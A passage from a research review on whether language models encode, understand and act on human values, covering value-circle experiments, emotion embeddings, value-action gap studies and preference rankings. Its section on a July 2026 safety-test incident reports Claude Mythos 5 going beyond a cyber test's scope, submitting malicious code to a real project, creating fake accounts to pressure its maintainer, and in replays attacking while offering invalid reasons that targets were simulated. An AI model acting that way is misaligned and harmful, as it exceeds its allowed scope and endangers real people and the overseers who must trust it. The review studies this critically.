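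Chetvergov and colleagues did not analyse whether the annotators' 376 disagreements, like the models' errors, were mainly between neighbouring values. If they were, the models' tendency to confuse neighbouring values would not be evidence for or against understanding, because even people who understand values well would be expected to do the same with ambiguous texts. The models' one-way errors would be more informative. If annotators who had read the definitions rarely mistook universalism for benevolence, the models would be missing either the definition or the distinction itself. Repeating the test with definitions in the prompt would show which.

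### Does the circle help a system recognise values?

If the circle contains useful information about which values occur together, a system should be more accurate when given that information. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso tried three ways of giving it to software that detects the nineteen values in sentences.

Training the software with larger penalties for guesses farther from the correct value on the circle raised macro-F1 from 0.293 to 0.296, a difference within the noise. A circle with the values in random order gave almost the same result (0.295). Giving the software partial credit during training for values near the correct one lowered the score to 0.165.

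The second approach left the trained software alone and changed how it chose its final set of values. Ordinarily, such software reports every value whose evidence is above a threshold. The new procedure instead chose the set with the highest total score:

score = evidence for each value in the set + up to 0.1 for each neighbouring pair − 0.2 for each opposing pair.

Suppose a sentence has evidence of 1.5 for power through dominance and 0.1 for benevolence as dependability, and anything above 0 passes the threshold. The ordinary method reports both values. The new procedure scores the pair at 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is less than the 1.5 for dominance alone, so it drops benevolence.

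The procedure changed the answers for about 2.5% of sentences and left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.294. This was expected, because Yeste and Rosso had chosen its settings so that accuracy could not fall much. The answers fit the circle slightly better, with a combined measure of misfit falling from 0.563 to 0.548. Using a random order, or an order based on which labels occurred together, barely changed this measure. However, the comparison favours the true circle because misfit is measured against it.

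The third approach was to describe the circle to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, in its prompt. With the description, the model assigned more values per sentence (1.50 instead of 1.07), and its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240. The description may have repeated information the model already had about how the values relate. Or the circle may be of little use for this task, because most sentences that express any value express only one. It should be more useful for predicting values that a text doesn't mention, as in the example of Anna, who quits her job to sail around the world.

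### What a circle costs

A circular arrangement can make it harder to tell similar concepts apart. Psychologists have also arranged emotions in a circle, by how pleasant and energetic they are. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, trained several models to embed texts expressing twelve emotions. One training method pushed all the emotions as far apart as possible. Another forced the similarity between two emotions to match the angle between them on the circle.

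The table shows results for three models with a standard network design. "Grouping" measures how well sorting the embeddings into clusters recovers the emotions, where 1 is perfect. "Circle" is the correlation between distances in the model and distances in the psychological theory.

| Training | mE5: grouping | mE5: circle | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: grouping | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: circle | Llama 3.2 3B: grouping | Llama 3.2 3B: circle |
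|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Separate the emotions | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Impose the circle | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Imposing the circle made the maps easier for people to read. It also made the emotions harder to distinguish, because twelve points evenly spaced on a flat circle are only 30° from their neighbours, while in a space with hundreds of dimensions all twelve can be about 90° apart. This disadvantage largely disappeared when there were few emotions or when the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions. Twenty values would be even harder to distinguish on a circle, with neighbours only 18° apart.

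Before any training, the two embedding models, mE5 and Qwen, already matched the circle of emotions fairly well. As they learned to separate the emotions, the match fell by more than 40% in both models with one network design, but with a second design it fell only in mE5. A model can therefore become much better at recognising concepts while matching the circle less closely.

The same could happen with values. To distinguish caring from dependability, a model needs more than their positions on the circle. It could keep a circle in two dimensions and use many others to separate neighbouring values. The circle would then account for little of the difference between values, and noise could easily hide it. A model could therefore recognise values well and still match Schwartz's circle weakly, and a nearly perfect match might even be a sign that the model blurs similar values.

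### Stated values and chosen actions

A model that recognises a value may not act on it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether the values a model states predict the actions it selects. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to create settings such as work in India or religion in the United States. In each setting, they asked models to rate their agreement with each of 56 values from Schwartz's earlier survey. In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

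The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. This is far better than chance. If a model agreed with a value 75% of the time in both tasks and the answers were unrelated, 37.5% of them would conflict. The study's main measure is an F1 score, which ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. This score makes the gap look wider because it measures how well the tasks agree on the rarer answer, rejection of a value. Shen and colleagues note that random answers would score only about 0.3.

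In 97% of its conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the value and chose the action against it in 82% of its conflicts. For instance, one model agreed with loyalty in the setting of American religion, but then chose to openly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them.

That example is a weak case of failing to act on a value. The option it chose contrasted criticism with "unwavering support" in every instance, which many loyal people would refuse to give. A person who values both loyalty and honesty could choose the same action without being inconsistent, just as Dana's colleague could be a good friend and still refuse to lie for her. Some of the actions also expressed their values poorly. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of them correct, so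 errors in the materials could account for a good part of the conflicts.

More importantly, choosing between two descriptions is still answering a question. Later studies have come closer to testing how models act. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and then wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue often didn't match the stated values, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more than correcting the reasoning did. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap between models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and their choices in realistic scenarios.

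*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) went further by making 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and kinds of work. Their choices are therefore not random, and a model's actions can reflect stable preferences even when they differ from what it says. But the models may share these preferences because they were trained similarly, and the preferences need not match the values the models would name if asked.

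### Predicting choices from a ranking of values

A ranking of values based on a model's past choices might predict its later choices better than its statements do. A researcher named Tim tested this in an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, using an existing collection of 43,960 questions. Each question puts two values in competition. The values come from a list of 3,302 that includes "copyright respect", "self-preservation" and "dramatic craft". A grading program scores how strongly the model's answer expresses each value.

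Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values and gave every value a strength, as chess ratings do for players. Apart from a correction for questions worded to favour one side, the probability that value A wins against value B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B)).

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" had a strength of −3.41, so dramatic craft should win more than 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the strengths were 1.71 and −0.02, so it should win about 85% of the time.

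On questions left out of the calculation, the rankings predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% to 64% for o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o. Chance would give 50%. Tim then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models, on 20 pairs of values. The rankings still did better than chance at predicting which value would dominate. The values in each pair differed greatly in strength, so the result does not extend to closely matched values.

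The rankings did not help to explain refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, but the models generally refused them just as often. For example, Grok-4 ranks academic excellence highly, so Tim added a boast about a calculus exam to an insulting request about women drivers. The exam gives the model no reason to help with the insult, so the failure is weak evidence about whether values influence refusals. Tim suggests that training may have given the models firm rules that outweigh other values.

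These results concern value priorities and do not depend on a circle, but a simple extension could test whether the circle matters too. Researchers could assign the 3,302 values to Schwartz's nineteen and replace the thousands of separate strengths with a single curve that peaks at one point on the circle and falls towards the opposite side. If this curve predicted new choices nearly as well as the full ranking, and better than the same curve with the values in random order, the circle would describe something about the model's own choices, which existing maps of value directions cannot establish.

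### An attack during a safety test

The clearest example of a gap between judgement and conduct is an accident during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that it went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

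The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. While attacking, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

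This is evidence against endorsement, at least in this kind of task. A model guided by concern for other people should have held back when it could tell that an attack would harm them. Even if the model believed during the attack that its targets were simulated, its reasons for believing so were invalid, and a value that it sets aside for any convenient excuse does little to guide its conduct.

The attack doesn't undermine the claim that the model encodes values, because a model can represent the difference between harming and helping without using that representation while it pursues a goal. But the claim that the model uses its representations of values has to be more specific, since its answers to direct questions may depend on them even if its actions during the attack did not. An experiment that steers a model's answers to a questionnaire therefore can't establish that the directions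 it used also influence what the model does as an agent.

Understanding is harder to assess. The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognise the harm, but during the attack it misjudged whether the people were real, which was the most important fact. This could be a failure of understanding under pressure, since applying a value correctly includes noticing that a situation calls for it. The model could also have understood the value and failed to act on it. The answers to direct questions better support the second interpretation, but they don't rule out the first, because the direct question pointed to the possible harm and the original task did not.

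### People who don't act on their values

People often fail to do what they think is right. Psychologists and economists have documented such gaps thoroughly, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, and Shen and colleagues took the term "value-action gap" from research on people, including a study of recycling among students in Hong Kong. A student who throws a bottle in the wrong bin can still understand what protecting the environment means, so the same kind of inconsistency in a model shouldn't be taken as proof that it doesn't understand values.

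That reply succeeds as a defence of the claim that the model understands values. It also weakens quick arguments that the model doesn't endorse them, because a person can sincerely hold a value and sometimes put comfort, habit or another goal first. Mythos 5 also had a competing goal, since its instructions were to obtain the data. Perhaps it gave some weight to other people's welfare but more to finishing the task.

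However, even a weakly held value should affect what someone does when the stakes rise. The student would probably take more care if a broken bottle in the wrong bin might injure a cleaner. Likewise, if Mythos 5 gives other people's welfare some weight, it should attack less often as the harm to them grows. People also show that they hold a value they have acted against when they feel guilty, apologise, try to repair the damage or make sacrifices for it on another occasion. Mythos 5's frequent attacks in the replays are stronger evidence than a single lapse would be that it doesn't endorse the value, but their frequency alone doesn't show whether it holds the value weakly or not at all.

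A fairer test would let the model choose its own tasks, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In Skimina and colleagues' phone survey, the value circle appeared only for freely chosen acts, and a model instructed to break into a network is not choosing freely in this sense. Researchers could vary the tasks on offer and check whether a model that tends to choose work serving one value also chooses work serving neighbouring values and avoids work serving the opposite value. They could then attach a penalty to each choice, such as a lower score on the main task, to see how much the model gives up for the value.
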